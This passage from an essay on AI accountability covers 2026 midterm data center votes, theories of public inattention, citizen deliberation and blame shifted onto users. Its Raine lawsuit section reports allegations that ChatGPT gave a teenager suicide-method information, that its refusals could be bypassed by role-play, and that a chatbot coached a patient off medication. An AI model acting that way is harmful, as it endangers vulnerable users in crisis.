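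Both figures can be right, because CNN asked voters to rate an issue and Cygnal asked what had driven their vote. A voter can rate any number of issues as major, but if she has to pick one, the poll doesn't record her second choice. Suppose that of 100 voters, 90 call the cost of living crucial or major, 75 say the same of corruption, 70 of health care and 56 of AI. With their views unchanged, the same voters are then asked to name only the most important issue, and 60 name the cost of living, 22 health care, 17 corruption and one AI.

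Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. Yet the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, notes that AI came last in several of NBC's exit polls, behind issues such as the cost of living and corruption. NBC's 56% probably doesn't independently confirm CNN's figure, because the totals match and the big American networks have long shared their exit polls, which suggests that both figures come from the same interviews.

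Other polls that asked for a top issue had similar results to Cygnal's. The Cato Institute cites an October poll by The New York Times and Siena in which less than 1% of the electorate named AI and data centers as the most important issue, and a Gallup poll in which voters ranked them tenth out of eleven. But almost every issue gets a small share of the answers to such questions. In Cygnal's *Survey of Likely 2026 General Election Voters* (2025), taken a year before the midterms, inflation and the economy came first with only 23%, followed by health care with 14%. After the midterms, the pollster J.L. Partners found that a third of voters had picked the cost of living or the economy and no other issue got more than 9%, according to Yeni Şafak's *Over a third of Trump’s 2024 voters skipped midterms* (2026).

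Ratings tend to exaggerate concern, because people who have just heard an issue named may call it major to avoid seeming irresponsible. Asking voters to choose a single issue hides any concern that isn't their greatest. The ratings are more useful for judging whether people cared at all, even if the true figure is somewhat below 56%. The 1% figure is better evidence of how little a member of Congress had to fear from ignoring AI. Cygnal's own respondents were not indifferent either. Mills reports that when the firm asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

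### What people voted for when AI was the question

Unlike a vote for Congress, which combines dozens of issues, a vote on a ballot measure concerns only one. On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local contests about data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Opponents of development won 40 of them. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures because they restricted or objected to data centers, and rejected 13 because they would have helped to build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centers and other large projects.

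These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that people don't act. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, and quotes a campaign group's estimate that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) describes how a coalition of lawyers and other residents helped more than a dozen Ohio communities draft their measures. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, banned data centers and removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved one for Meta. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) reports that the group Conserve Ohio now wants a statewide vote in 2027.

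The 41 contests don't represent the whole country. The Cato Institute points out that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, and measures like these usually reach the ballot where someone has already proposed a project or organised against one. National polls show similar opposition, though. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), 63% of voters didn't want an AI data center nearby and 13% supported one.

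It is much less clear that voters were acting out of concern for safety. The measures regulated buildings, and according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), the most common type capped electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts. Others covered facility size, the loss of farmland or residents' say in approvals. None of these limits would have changed how OpenAI monitored its agents in July, and a developer that can't build in one Ohio town can train the same model somewhere else.

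People's own explanations are mostly local too. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 American adults about data centers in their communities. 65% were opposed, and the researchers asked people to explain why in their own words.

| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment, such as water use | 28% |
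| Quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Distrust of AI and its industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Only the third reason concerns AI itself, and environmental harm came up about twice as often. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. Jobs matter to people on both sides. Young union members in Michigan told a Democratic campaign adviser that they feared for their careers, while the WVXU report cites the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's case that data centers bring investment and employment.

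Someone can also oppose a data center and still want AI research to continue. In the CNBC poll, nearly 55% of Trump's MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, and 27% preferred a pause. But 29% of the same group would support a data center within ten miles of their home, and 40% would oppose one. Angela Huffman, who helped organize the opposition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, told reporters that she does not oppose AI in general.

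On the other hand, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who think AI does more harm than good opposed local data centers, while those who think it will help society were more open to them. Some complaints about water and noise may therefore stem from a general distrust of AI, which is harder to explain to a pollster or a planning board. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the same webinar as Buchanan, also thought that wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw data centers. Data centers could also affect how people see AI, since a household whose electricity bill has doubled may think worse of the technology.

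Residents probably voted mainly out of concern about land, water and power, and partly out of distrust of AI. The lack of votes about safety doesn't prove they were indifferent to it, because no town had a measure on how companies should test their models. Residents could vote on the building at the edge of town, and they did. This suggests that many citizens act when a decision is local and theirs to make. We don't know how they would have acted on a national proposal to inspect AI laboratories.

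### Why people might choose not to know

Most Americans have heard of AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, 47% said they had heard a lot about it, up from 26% in 2022. But people can hear about AI without understanding it. When Pew gave people six everyday examples in late 2022 and asked which involved AI, 30% got all six right. Knowing which safeguard a developer left out of a particular test is much harder, even when the information is public.

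The economist Anthony Downs explained in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) why sensible people might not learn such things. Information takes time to gather, and it helps a voter only if her vote changes the result. Suppose she has a one in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and would personally gain $100,000 if the better candidate won. Her vote is worth $100,000 ÷ 10,000,000 to her, or one cent, so it would make no sense to spend an evening reading a developer's safety report. Economists call this rational ignorance.

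Downs also saw that producers have more incentive than everyone else to stay informed. A company that stands to lose $50 million from a clause in a bill can afford to have several people study that clause, while each citizen who would benefit slightly has no reason to read it, so legislators hear mostly from the company.

A well-known difficulty with the theory is that it also seems to make voting irrational. One cent isn't worth the walk to the polling station, yet more than 100 million Americans voted in the 2022 midterms. In *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007), Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan argued that voting can be rational because people also vote for the good of others. If the better candidate would benefit each of 340 million people by $100, the total gain is $34 billion. A one in 10 million chance of producing it is worth $3,400 to someone who cares about others as much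 as herself. A larger electorate lowers the chance of deciding the election, but it also raises the number of people who benefit, so the value of a vote doesn't shrink towards zero.

The $3,400 figure depends on generous assumptions. Gelman, Nate Silver and Edlin later estimated that an average American had about a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election, and that only voters in a few closely contested states had a chance near one in 10 million. Most people also care less about strangers than about themselves. The figure is also the value of a vote for the better candidate. Someone who guesses is as likely to help the worse one, so her vote is worth nothing on average. If studying raises her chance of choosing correctly from 50% to 60%, her vote is worth a fifth of the full value, because she still has a 40% chance of helping the worse candidate.

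| Assumptions | Value of a vote for the better candidate | Value of studying, if it raises the chance of choosing well from 50% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Own gain of $100,000, chance of 1 in 10 million | $0.01 | $0.002 |
| $100 each for 340 million people, chance of 1 in 10 million | $3,400 | $680 |
| The same gain, chance of 1 in 60 million | $567 | $113 |
| The same, but a stranger's dollar counts as ten cents | $57 | $11 |

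Under the most cautious of the public-spirited assumptions, in the last row, voting is still worth an hour, but studying AI policy is hardly worth several evenings. The reply by Edlin and his colleagues is therefore stronger as an explanation of why people vote than as a reason to expect them to be well informed. The stakes of AI could be far higher than $100 a person, which would make study worthwhile. But a citizen would already have to know something about the risk to see that, and the candidates would have to differ on it.

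Voters can also do well without much study. For *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), the political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed Californians who had just voted on five complicated proposals to reform car insurance. Those who knew few details but knew which proposals the insurance industry supported voted much like well-informed voters. A citizen who can't evaluate a containment system may still be able to find out which bill the developers are fighting and who has looked at it independently. This shortcut works less well when developers publicly support regulation but disagree in private about what it should contain.

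Rational ignorance fits the pattern of the midterms quite well. Residents of Trenton, Ohio, didn't have to seek out electricity prices, because they arrived with the bill every month. Information about a company's internal tests is hard to obtain, and in the Hugging Face case the public couldn't obtain it at all until the damage was done. Whether or not such ignorance excuses citizens, it is poor evidence that they didn't care.

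### Technological somnambulism

The political theorist Langdon Winner thought public inattention had a deeper cause than the effort of getting information. In an essay in *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), he wrote that "we so willingly sleepwalk" through changes in the conditions of our own lives, which he called technological somnambulism. In his view, people think of a technology as a tool that they pick up, use and put down. Engineers are supposed to know how it works and customers decide what to do with it, so nobody has the job of asking how it will change everyone's lives. Someone may know how to build a car, how to drive it and what the traffic laws are without ever having considered how cars affect a city or the people who walk in it.

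Winner and Downs predict different public behavior. If Downs is right, people will pay attention once information is easy to get or they have more say. If Winner is right, they will keep asking whether a product is convenient or affordable and won't ask whether society should have it, even if asking takes no effort.

Some of the evidence from 2026 counts against Winner. When Buchanan's firm told focus groups that data centers support services such as Netflix and GPS navigation, participants replied that those services already worked well and asked why anyone needed more data centers. They were asking what the technology is for, which Winner's sleepwalkers would not be expected to do. But they were asking about a large building that they could see. Many of the same people presumably use chatbots at work without having decided that their work should depend on them, and the polls don't measure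 how often they think about that. Winner's idea is also hard to test, because a critic can always say that a public that accepts a technology is asleep. Anyone judging the claim should require independent evidence that people didn't consider the matter, rather than infer it from their acceptance.

### What citizens did with a real say

In the summer of 1976, Harvard was planning a laboratory for recombinant DNA research at the second-highest of four levels of containment. Several of its biologists objected, including the Nobel laureate George Wald. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, read about the plan in a newspaper and called public hearings. The city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend the riskier experiments for three months. It later extended the pause and set up a citizens' board to advise the council.

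The city manager appointed residents with no stake in the research to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. They included a structural engineer, a physician, a nun who worked in a hospital, and a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business. Over about four months, they heard dozens of hours of testimony from scientists on both sides and had the scientists question one another. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the new federal guidelines and some extra local conditions, such as further monitoring of the modified organisms and a city oversight committee. They wrote that the pursuit of knowledge does not justify exposing the public to risk "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". The council turned the recommendations into law in February.

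The Cambridge board is the best historical evidence that ordinary citizens can master a technical safeguard if they have time, access to experts and a decision to make. Its members neither panicked nor simply deferred to the universities. It helped that the laboratories were inside the city, which had the power to stop them, and that the board mainly considered health and safety, not whether anyone should engineer genes at all. Because the board was small and appointed, it can't show that most Cambridge residents would have made the same effort.

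Britain tried to involve many more people in 2003, before deciding whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops. The government paid for a national debate called *GM Nation?*, which an independent board ran over six weeks that summer. Organisers and local groups held more than 600 meetings, and the public returned about 37,000 questionnaires. More than half of respondents said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain.

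People who give up an evening to discuss GM crops tend to have strong views about them. In *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making* (2005), Pidgeon and colleagues tested how much this had affected the debate's result. In their representative survey, 36% of people opposed GM food, 13% supported it, and 39% neither supported nor opposed it. The debate had found real opposition but made it look more widespread and more settled than it was. Most of the country also took no part, since 37,000 questionnaires is fewer than one per thousand people.

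The organisers had foreseen part of this problem, so they also recruited 77 people who had not been active on the issue. These people met in small groups, spent two weeks finding out about GM crops for themselves, and met again. They became more willing to accept that GM might bring some benefits, for example in medicine, but more worried about its risks and more opposed to it overall. Learning more had led the Cambridge board to approve a technology but moved these groups towards rejecting one. Developers who expect better-informed citizens to come round to their view, as in the deficit model, can't rely on either case.

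*GM Nation?* had much less authority than the Cambridge board. The government had promised a written response but kept the decision for itself, and the debate ended before scientists published the results of large field trials that were meant to inform it. In March 2004 ministers approved one variety of GM maize, subject to conditions, and refused to allow GM beet and oilseed rape as they had been grown in the trials. The maker of the maize soon abandoned it, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. Opponents had some influence on this outcome, but participants could fairly wonder how much the six weeks of meetings had contributed.

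### Public input that AI companies run

AI companies have also invited the public to take part. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI, which asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an online tool that shows people one another's statements and finds those that different groups agree on. Anthropic turned the results into a "constitution", a written list of principles, and used it to train a research version of its model Claude. Anthropic found that this version performed about as well on general tests as one trained on the company's own principles, and showed less social bias. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution of a model it released.

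OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each that year to experiment with democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, objected in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that the teams' role was purely advisory and had no connection to OpenAI's decisions about what to release. OpenAI went somewhat further in August 2025, when it compared the views of about 1,000 people with its published rules for model behaviour and changed some of the rules.

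| Exercise | Who took part | What they considered | Authority of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge board, 1976–77 | A few residents whom the city appointed | Whether risky research could proceed, and with which safeguards | Advice, which the council made law |
| *GM Nation?*, 2003 | Anyone who wished to, plus 77 recruits | Whether Britain should grow GM crops | Advice, which the government had to answer in writing |
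| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 American adults | How a chatbot should behave | The company chose what to use |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Ten teams and the people they consulted | How to collect the public's views | Advice, which the company could ignore |

The company exercises were more representative than a Cambridge committee or a self-selected public meeting, and Anthropic's produced a working model, which few consultations do. But the participants answered a narrower question, how a chatbot should talk to its users. They had no say in whether the company should release it, what tests it should pass first or who should see the results. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that companies that run such programmes control the agenda and may leave out whatever would disrupt their business. They want the public to be able to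 challenge decisions as well as contribute to them, which requires independent information, the ability to organise and a body outside the company that can settle disputes.

The Odyssean Institute quotes statements from Anthropic's participants, including "AI should be more convenient". Its post blames the organisers for giving participants too little background on the task and on how language models work, though a critic of the public might take such statements as proof that ordinary people have nothing useful to say about AI. The comparison with Cambridge supports the post's explanation but can't prove it. Cambridge gave a few residents four months, expert witnesses and a decision that the council was waiting for, while Anthropic's participants gave their views online, without comparable preparation, to a company that had promised to experiment with those views.

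## Telling users' mistakes from blame moved onto users

Companies can also blame users for handling a product carelessly or breaking its rules. Sometimes they are right, but the accusation can make one decision by a developer look like thousands of separate mistakes by its customers.

Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot, and one in 10,000 comes to serious harm after acting on a bad answer. Each of those 1,000 cases may have its own explanation. One user was tired, another was ill, and another ignored the warning. But if the developer halved the number of bad answers, roughly 500 fewer people would be harmed, even if no user became more careful. An inquiry that examines the cases one at a time could easily miss this, because no single case shows the rate of bad answers.

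### The i-frame and the s-frame

*The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2023) describes two ways of looking at such a problem, each with its own remedies. The i-frame focuses on how individuals think and behave, and the s-frame on the system of rules, norms and institutions around them.

| Problem | i-frame remedy | s-frame remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Gruesome labels on packets | Tobacco taxes and smoking bans |
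| Climate change | Calculators for a household's emissions | A carbon tax |
| Bad advice from chatbots | A reminder to check the answers | Compulsory tests before release |

Chater and Loewenstein look for the cause of a problem by comparing places and periods. Their comparisons cast doubt on an explanation behavioural scientists have often given for obesity and poor retirement saving, that people prefer immediate pleasure. There is no evidence that this preference has changed in step with obesity, and people who migrate often take on the obesity patterns of their new home. Australia was once behind the United States in retirement saving, but moved well ahead after it made employers and workers contribute and banned nearly all early withdrawals. An increase in Australians' willpower is an unlikely explanation. A judge can make the same kind of comparison for AI. If similar users come to harm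 much more often with one company's chatbot than with another's, their carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason.

Remedies aimed at individuals also tend to achieve less than their supporters expect. Chater and Loewenstein cite an analysis of 126 randomised trials by two American "nudge units", which try to improve people's choices through small changes such as a reworded letter. The nudges in these trials had an average effect of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for those described in academic journals. An effect this small can still justify sending a cheap letter, but it isn't enough to replace a regulation.

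### Whether advice to individuals weakens support for rules

Advice that merely failed would do little damage, but Chater and Loewenstein make the more serious claim that it draws support away from stronger measures. In experiments by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, people who heard about a possible nudge towards green energy became less willing to support a carbon tax. In Japan, Werfel randomly chose some households to report what they did to save energy, and these households supported a carbon tax less than others did. Listing their own efforts seems to have made those efforts look more important than government action.

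The effect is probably small. Maki and colleagues reviewed many studies and found that environmentally friendly behaviour reduced support for environmental policy only slightly. Hagmann and colleagues also found that support for the tax rose when they told people how little the nudge would achieve. So advice to individuals seems to do the most political damage when someone exaggerates what it can achieve.

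One party can be more to blame without anyone else being less to blame, though people also tend to treat responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided. Each of Parfit's two shooters is fully to blame for the death, and a careless developer is no less to blame because a user was careless too.

The journal published several replies with the article. Hertwig (2023), in *The real cause of our complicity*, agrees that behavioural scientists have helped companies blame individuals, but traces the problem to the field's preoccupation with human weakness. Gal and Rucker (2023), in *Behavioral winter*, doubt that the proposed alternatives leave behavioural science with much to offer policymakers. Other critics point out that systems rarely change until many individuals press for it. This is the most important objection for a dispute about the public, but Chater and Loewenstein can accept it, because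 someone who campaigns for a law is acting as an individual to change the system. A company that addresses her only as a customer, with tips on using its product, ignores that role.

### How oil and tobacco companies described their customers

In the early 2000s the oil company BP promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint, partly through a calculator that nearly 300,000 people used in 2004. Chater and Loewenstein see the campaign as part of a pattern in which a company presents a problem as one of individual responsibility and researchers look for ways to help individuals do better, while the company lobbies over the rules, which matter more.

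Supran and Oreskes (2021), in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, looked for such a pattern in 180 of the company's documents: 72 peer-reviewed papers, 32 internal documents and 76 advertorials (paid advertisements laid out like articles) from The New York Times. They first used software to find words that were unusually common in one kind of document compared with another. They then used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, and read the advertorials closely to see how these framed climate change.

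The advertorials repeatedly called warming a "risk", which made it sound less certain, and described oil as a response to consumers' "demand" for energy. In this account, customers cause the problem by needing energy that the company merely supplies. Supran and Oreskes warn that the industry can use the same argument to oppose lawsuits and regulation.

Part of the contrast is unsurprising, since advertisements, unlike papers on atmospheric chemistry, address customers. Talk of demand is also partly accurate, because people want fuel, and most of the carbon dioxide from a barrel of oil enters the air when someone burns it. But demand also depends on factors such as fuel standards and the price of alternatives, and oil companies lobby over both.

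Tobacco companies had already tried this approach. In *The Origins of Personal Responsibility Rhetoric in News Coverage of the Tobacco Industry*, Mejia and colleagues (2014) analysed coverage from 1966 to 1991 and found that before 1977 the industry seldom argued openly that smokers were responsible, but did so more often afterwards. The argument conflicted with the industry's public claim that nobody had proved smoking harmful, because smokers could hardly have knowingly accepted a danger that the sellers said might not exist.

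Many smokers blame themselves. In focus groups for *Older smokers could be the strongest supporters for U.S. government regulation*, one man said he couldn't blame the tobacco companies because he still had "the ultimate choice". In another group, a woman called smoking her own decision, and a man replied that she couldn't have made a responsible one because "you didn't know what you were smoking." His reply is a good reason not to treat users' remorse as proof of fault, since they may be judging themselves without knowing what the company knew.

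In a third example, car makers long avoided stricter regulation by insisting that drivers were the problem, including in disputes over seat belts and airbags, according to *Corporate practices and health*. Drivers do cause many crashes, but an airbag protects people whether or not the driver was careful, so blaming drivers was never a good argument against requiring airbags.

### Moralising the use of AI

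*How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) argues that the same thing is happening with AI. It objects to treating each person's use of AI as a test of character, because this draws attention away from the companies and governments that decide how AI works and who may sell it.

Reports on AI's energy use often give figures for a single query, and people have urged users to save electricity by not thanking chatbots. Coverage of AI in universities focused on students who cheat, and nearly half of American workers say they hide their use of AI to avoid judgement. But companies design these products to encourage use. A chatbot that suggests a follow-up question after every answer makes it harder for users to save electricity, and one that sounds confident when it is wrong makes it harder for them to spot errors.

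The political part of the argument is that public debate has limited room, so the more people judge one another, the less they discuss product recalls, compensation and new laws. Maitra and colleagues say that studies of the climate debate often find that the two ways of assigning responsibility exclude each other. That seems too strong, given how small the effect on policy support was in Maki's review, and they offer no comparable evidence about AI. The midterm votes on data centers also suggest that years of argument about cheating and politeness to chatbots did not stop people from acting politically. Someone who disapproves of her neighbour's use of AI may even be more likely to vote for restrictions.

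The article also puts the fans who criticised Taylor Swift for allegedly using AI in a video into the same trend as companies that tell customers to be careful. But the fans had no product to defend, unlike Sam Altman, who told a Senate hearing that OpenAI wants to give adults a lot of freedom and trust them to be responsible. His argument is worth considering, since most adults use chatbots without harm and would resent heavy restrictions. But it doesn't settle what a company should do for a child or for an adult in a crisis.

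### Disclaimers and terms of use

ChatGPT displays the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Character.ai, which lets users talk to invented characters, reminds them that the AI isn't a real person, and the companion app Replika warns that AI is not equipped to give advice. Maitra and colleagues accept that such notices may be sensible, but ask why apps that need them are open to teenagers.

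A product can need a warning and still deserve to be on sale, as most medicines do. But drug makers don't rely on the leaflet alone, since regulators also test the drug and pharmacists control who gets it. ChatGPT's notice is accurate, and a user who knows a subject can act on it, but it helps much less when she is asking because she can't judge the answer. Ignoring good advice also isn't always blameworthy. *Against Moral Responsibilisation of Health* argues that people have reasons of their own to eat well and exercise, but don't necessarily wrong anyone if they fail to.

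Terms of use go further than disclaimers because the user agrees to them as a contract. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2024) applied to individual users of ChatGPT from 11 December that year. ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability* summarises a clause that caps what OpenAI owes a user at the past 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more. ConductAtlas, which tracks such terms, classes the clause as common and found it on 287 of 352 platforms.

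Contracts like these have limited force when someone is hurt. Under American product law, a disclaimer generally doesn't protect the seller of a new product from a valid claim for physical injury, although courts are still deciding when a chatbot counts as a product. Minors can usually cancel contracts they make. Breaking a term is weak evidence that the user is to blame if the company knew that few people read the terms and did little to enforce them. It is stronger evidence if the company stated the rule clearly when it mattered and the user deliberately got around it.

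### The misuse defence in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous autumn and later talked to it about wanting to die. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product. They allege that the chatbot gave him information about methods and helped him plan.

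OpenAI responded in November, claiming that the harm resulted at least partly from Raine's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). The company said that under its terms, users may not seek advice on self-harm and should not rely on its output as their only source of truth. It also pointed to the rule that users under 18 need a parent's consent (EMARKETER, *OpenAI defends ChatGPT amid lawsuits over mental health harms*).

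OpenAI also disputed that ChatGPT caused Raine's death, an argument that could succeed even if the one about misuse fails. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that Raine had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI says the complaint quotes his chats selectively, but outsiders can't check this because the full logs are sealed.

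The misuse argument is much weaker. California's standard jury instruction treats misuse as a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, and a company that forbids a use in its terms has plainly thought of it. Fortune (2025) also reports that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 messages in Raine's chats for self-harm. Staff may not have read them, but software that could detect those messages could also have alerted someone or ended the conversation. The 100 referrals to help show that a safeguard was working, but also that the system kept detecting a risk and continued the conversation. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act."

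A better argument for OpenAI is that doing more would have drawbacks. The company estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Having people read all those chats would invade users' privacy, and cutting off someone in despair may make things worse. But the company had options with fewer drawbacks for minors. Thubron reports that after the lawsuit it stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18. American courts often refuse to treat a later repair as proof of earlier fault, because that would discourage repairs, but an inquiry can use the repair as evidence that the precaution was possible.

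The Raines also say that OpenAI already had the means to block conversations about self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes their allegation that the company chose not to, although it blocked requests for copyrighted material. The parents of Bowen Wan, who died at 31, make a similar comparison in a lawsuit from October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models let users override guidance on medical advice but not the ban on reproducing copyrighted text. The comparison shows that OpenAI could make a rule firm when it wanted to. But a firm rule might not work as well for self-harm or medical advice, because software can recognise a copied page more easily than a dangerous conversation,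 and many people benefit from asking about their health.

The courts have not yet settled any of this for the Raines. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge combined their case with 11 others, a move OpenAI supported and Raine's father opposed. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) suspended most proceedings until a trial judge took over. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that by August Judge Ethan Schulman was in charge and had approved the families' team of lead lawyers. In October eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these suits to earlier claims against Meta. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still described the families as waiting to learn whether the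 law can hold the company responsible. There was no reported ruling on the misuse defence.

### When the user is at fault

In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. The product made the mistake easier, but lawyers are trained to check citations, have access to the databases, and owe a professional duty to the court. Maitra and colleagues agree that courts have been right to penalise lawyers for this.

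The fine also gives other lawyers a reason to check what a chatbot writes. If courts blamed only the developer, a lawyer could save an hour by filing the chatbot's text unchecked, and clients, opponents and judges would have to deal with the errors. This argument for blaming users is strongest when they endanger other people and much weaker when they mainly endanger themselves, because their own safety already gives them a strong reason to take care. The chance that a court might later call his conduct misuse would not have led anyone in Raine's position to protect himself better.

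Adults can also defeat a safeguard on purpose. Someone who spends days getting around a chatbot's refusals to defraud people bears most of the blame for the fraud. The developer's share grows if the trick was simple and well known. The Raines, for example, allege in their complaint that a user could get past ChatGPT's safeguards by pretending to be a fictional character.

### Foresight, cost and lobbying

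To judge whether a company is blaming users fairly, a reader can first ask who could have foreseen the misuse. The company usually knows more than any user, because it sees millions of conversations and each user sees only their own. But foresight alone doesn't make a company responsible. A company that makes kitchen knives can foresee that someone will use one as a weapon, but it can do little to prevent this.

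It therefore matters who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, a question that Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar, made central to accident law in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). The answer depends on the total cost of prevention, which can be large even if each user's share is tiny. Suppose a check costs a user $1 in time, and users would have to make it 50 million times a year. An equally effective $10 million fix by the developer would save $40 million. But if only lawyers needed to check, and they had a million citations to verify, their checks would cost $1 million, less than the developer's fix, and they have to verify citations anyway. A cheap precaution is also no use if the person can't be expected to take it. Someone in a mental health crisis, or an operator in what Elish called a moral crumple zone, may have no realistic chance of taking a precaution that looks easy afterwards.

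The last clue is the company's lobbying. Its advice to individuals is more suspicious if it also opposes a rule that would protect people who don't follow that advice, as car makers did with airbags. Opposition doesn't refute the company's claims, since the advice may be sound and the rule a bad one, but it is a reason to examine them more closely. OpenAI's record on children is mixed by this standard. In January 2026 it agreed with Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, to support a joint California ballot measure on children's use of AI, after the two had promoted rival versions. That weakens the accusation that OpenAI wants no rules for young users, but it doesn't make Raine's conversations less foreseeable.

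A user can be careless even when all these signs suggest that the developer is at fault. Under comparative fault rules, a court can then reduce the damages to reflect the user's share of the blame while still finding the developer at fault.

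## What citizens owe and when they share responsibility

Someone who uses chatbots carefully, or never uses one, may still owe something as a citizen. In a democracy, the people can decide how to govern a dangerous technology. If those with authority over a danger must answer for deciding badly or not deciding, the people must answer for weak safeguards. But they hold this authority only collectively. No American could have brought about outside inspection of AI tests alone, though the electorate could have. Anyone who wants to hold individual citizens responsible has to explain how the electorate's responsibility passes to each member and what it requires of them.

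### What citizens may have to bear for their state

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers gave one explanation in lectures just after the Second World War, which he published as *The Question of German Guilt* (1946). The Nazis had forced him out of his university post and threatened his Jewish wife. He wanted to know what Germans owed for crimes that many of them had not committed.

Jaspers distinguished four kinds of guilt by who may judge them. Courts judge criminal guilt, which belongs to people who broke the law. Each person judges their own moral guilt by conscience, and God judges metaphysical guilt, the failure to stand by a fellow human being. Political guilt falls on every citizen of a modern state, because everyone shares responsibility for the government they live under. Citizens must bear the consequences of what their state did, such as reparations, even if they did nothing wrong.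 Jaspers's only condition is citizenship, so an American who campaigned for AI safety laws for years would share the consequences of her government's failure with neighbours who never thought about the issue.

Membership alone seems too little to make citizens responsible for harm their state causes, especially in a dictatorship. Anna Stilz, in *Collective Responsibility and the State* (2011), limits this responsibility to citizens of states that protect their basic rights and give them a say. She argues that people need a common authority to define and enforce their rights, and that a state that does so acts on behalf of all its citizens, including those who oppose a particular decision. They take on "task responsibility", a duty to help repair the harm, without necessarily deserving blame.

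*Two Failed Accounts of Citizen Responsibility for State Action* disputes Stilz's assumption that citizens who owe a state obedience also authorise what it does. The objection has some force. A driver should obey an officer who is directing traffic, but it doesn't follow that the officer acts in her name if he takes a bribe. The article also argues that the duty Stilz assigns to citizens is usually redundant, because if the government compensates the victims itself, citizens only have to pay the taxes they already owed.

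*Collective Responsibility for Unjust Wars* (2012) accepts that Stilz's argument could work for state actions that are wrong but excusable, but denies that the 2003 invasion of Iraq, her main example, was one of them. Her argument may apply better to weak AI safeguards than to wars. A legislature that did not act in 2023 because experts disagreed about the danger may have made an excusable mistake, but a legislature that blocked a safeguard it knew people needed does not have that excuse.

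The political theorist Avia Pasternak (2021) thinks a state may pass the cost of its wrongs on to citizens only if they intend to play their part in maintaining its institutions, according to *Citizenship as strict liability* (2022), a review of her book. Citizens don't have to support the policy that caused the harm. But in EUROPP's *Who should pay for a state's wrongdoings?* (2021), she explains that their membership must not feel alien to them or forced on them. She cites surveys in which most citizens of democracies call their state an important part of their identity.

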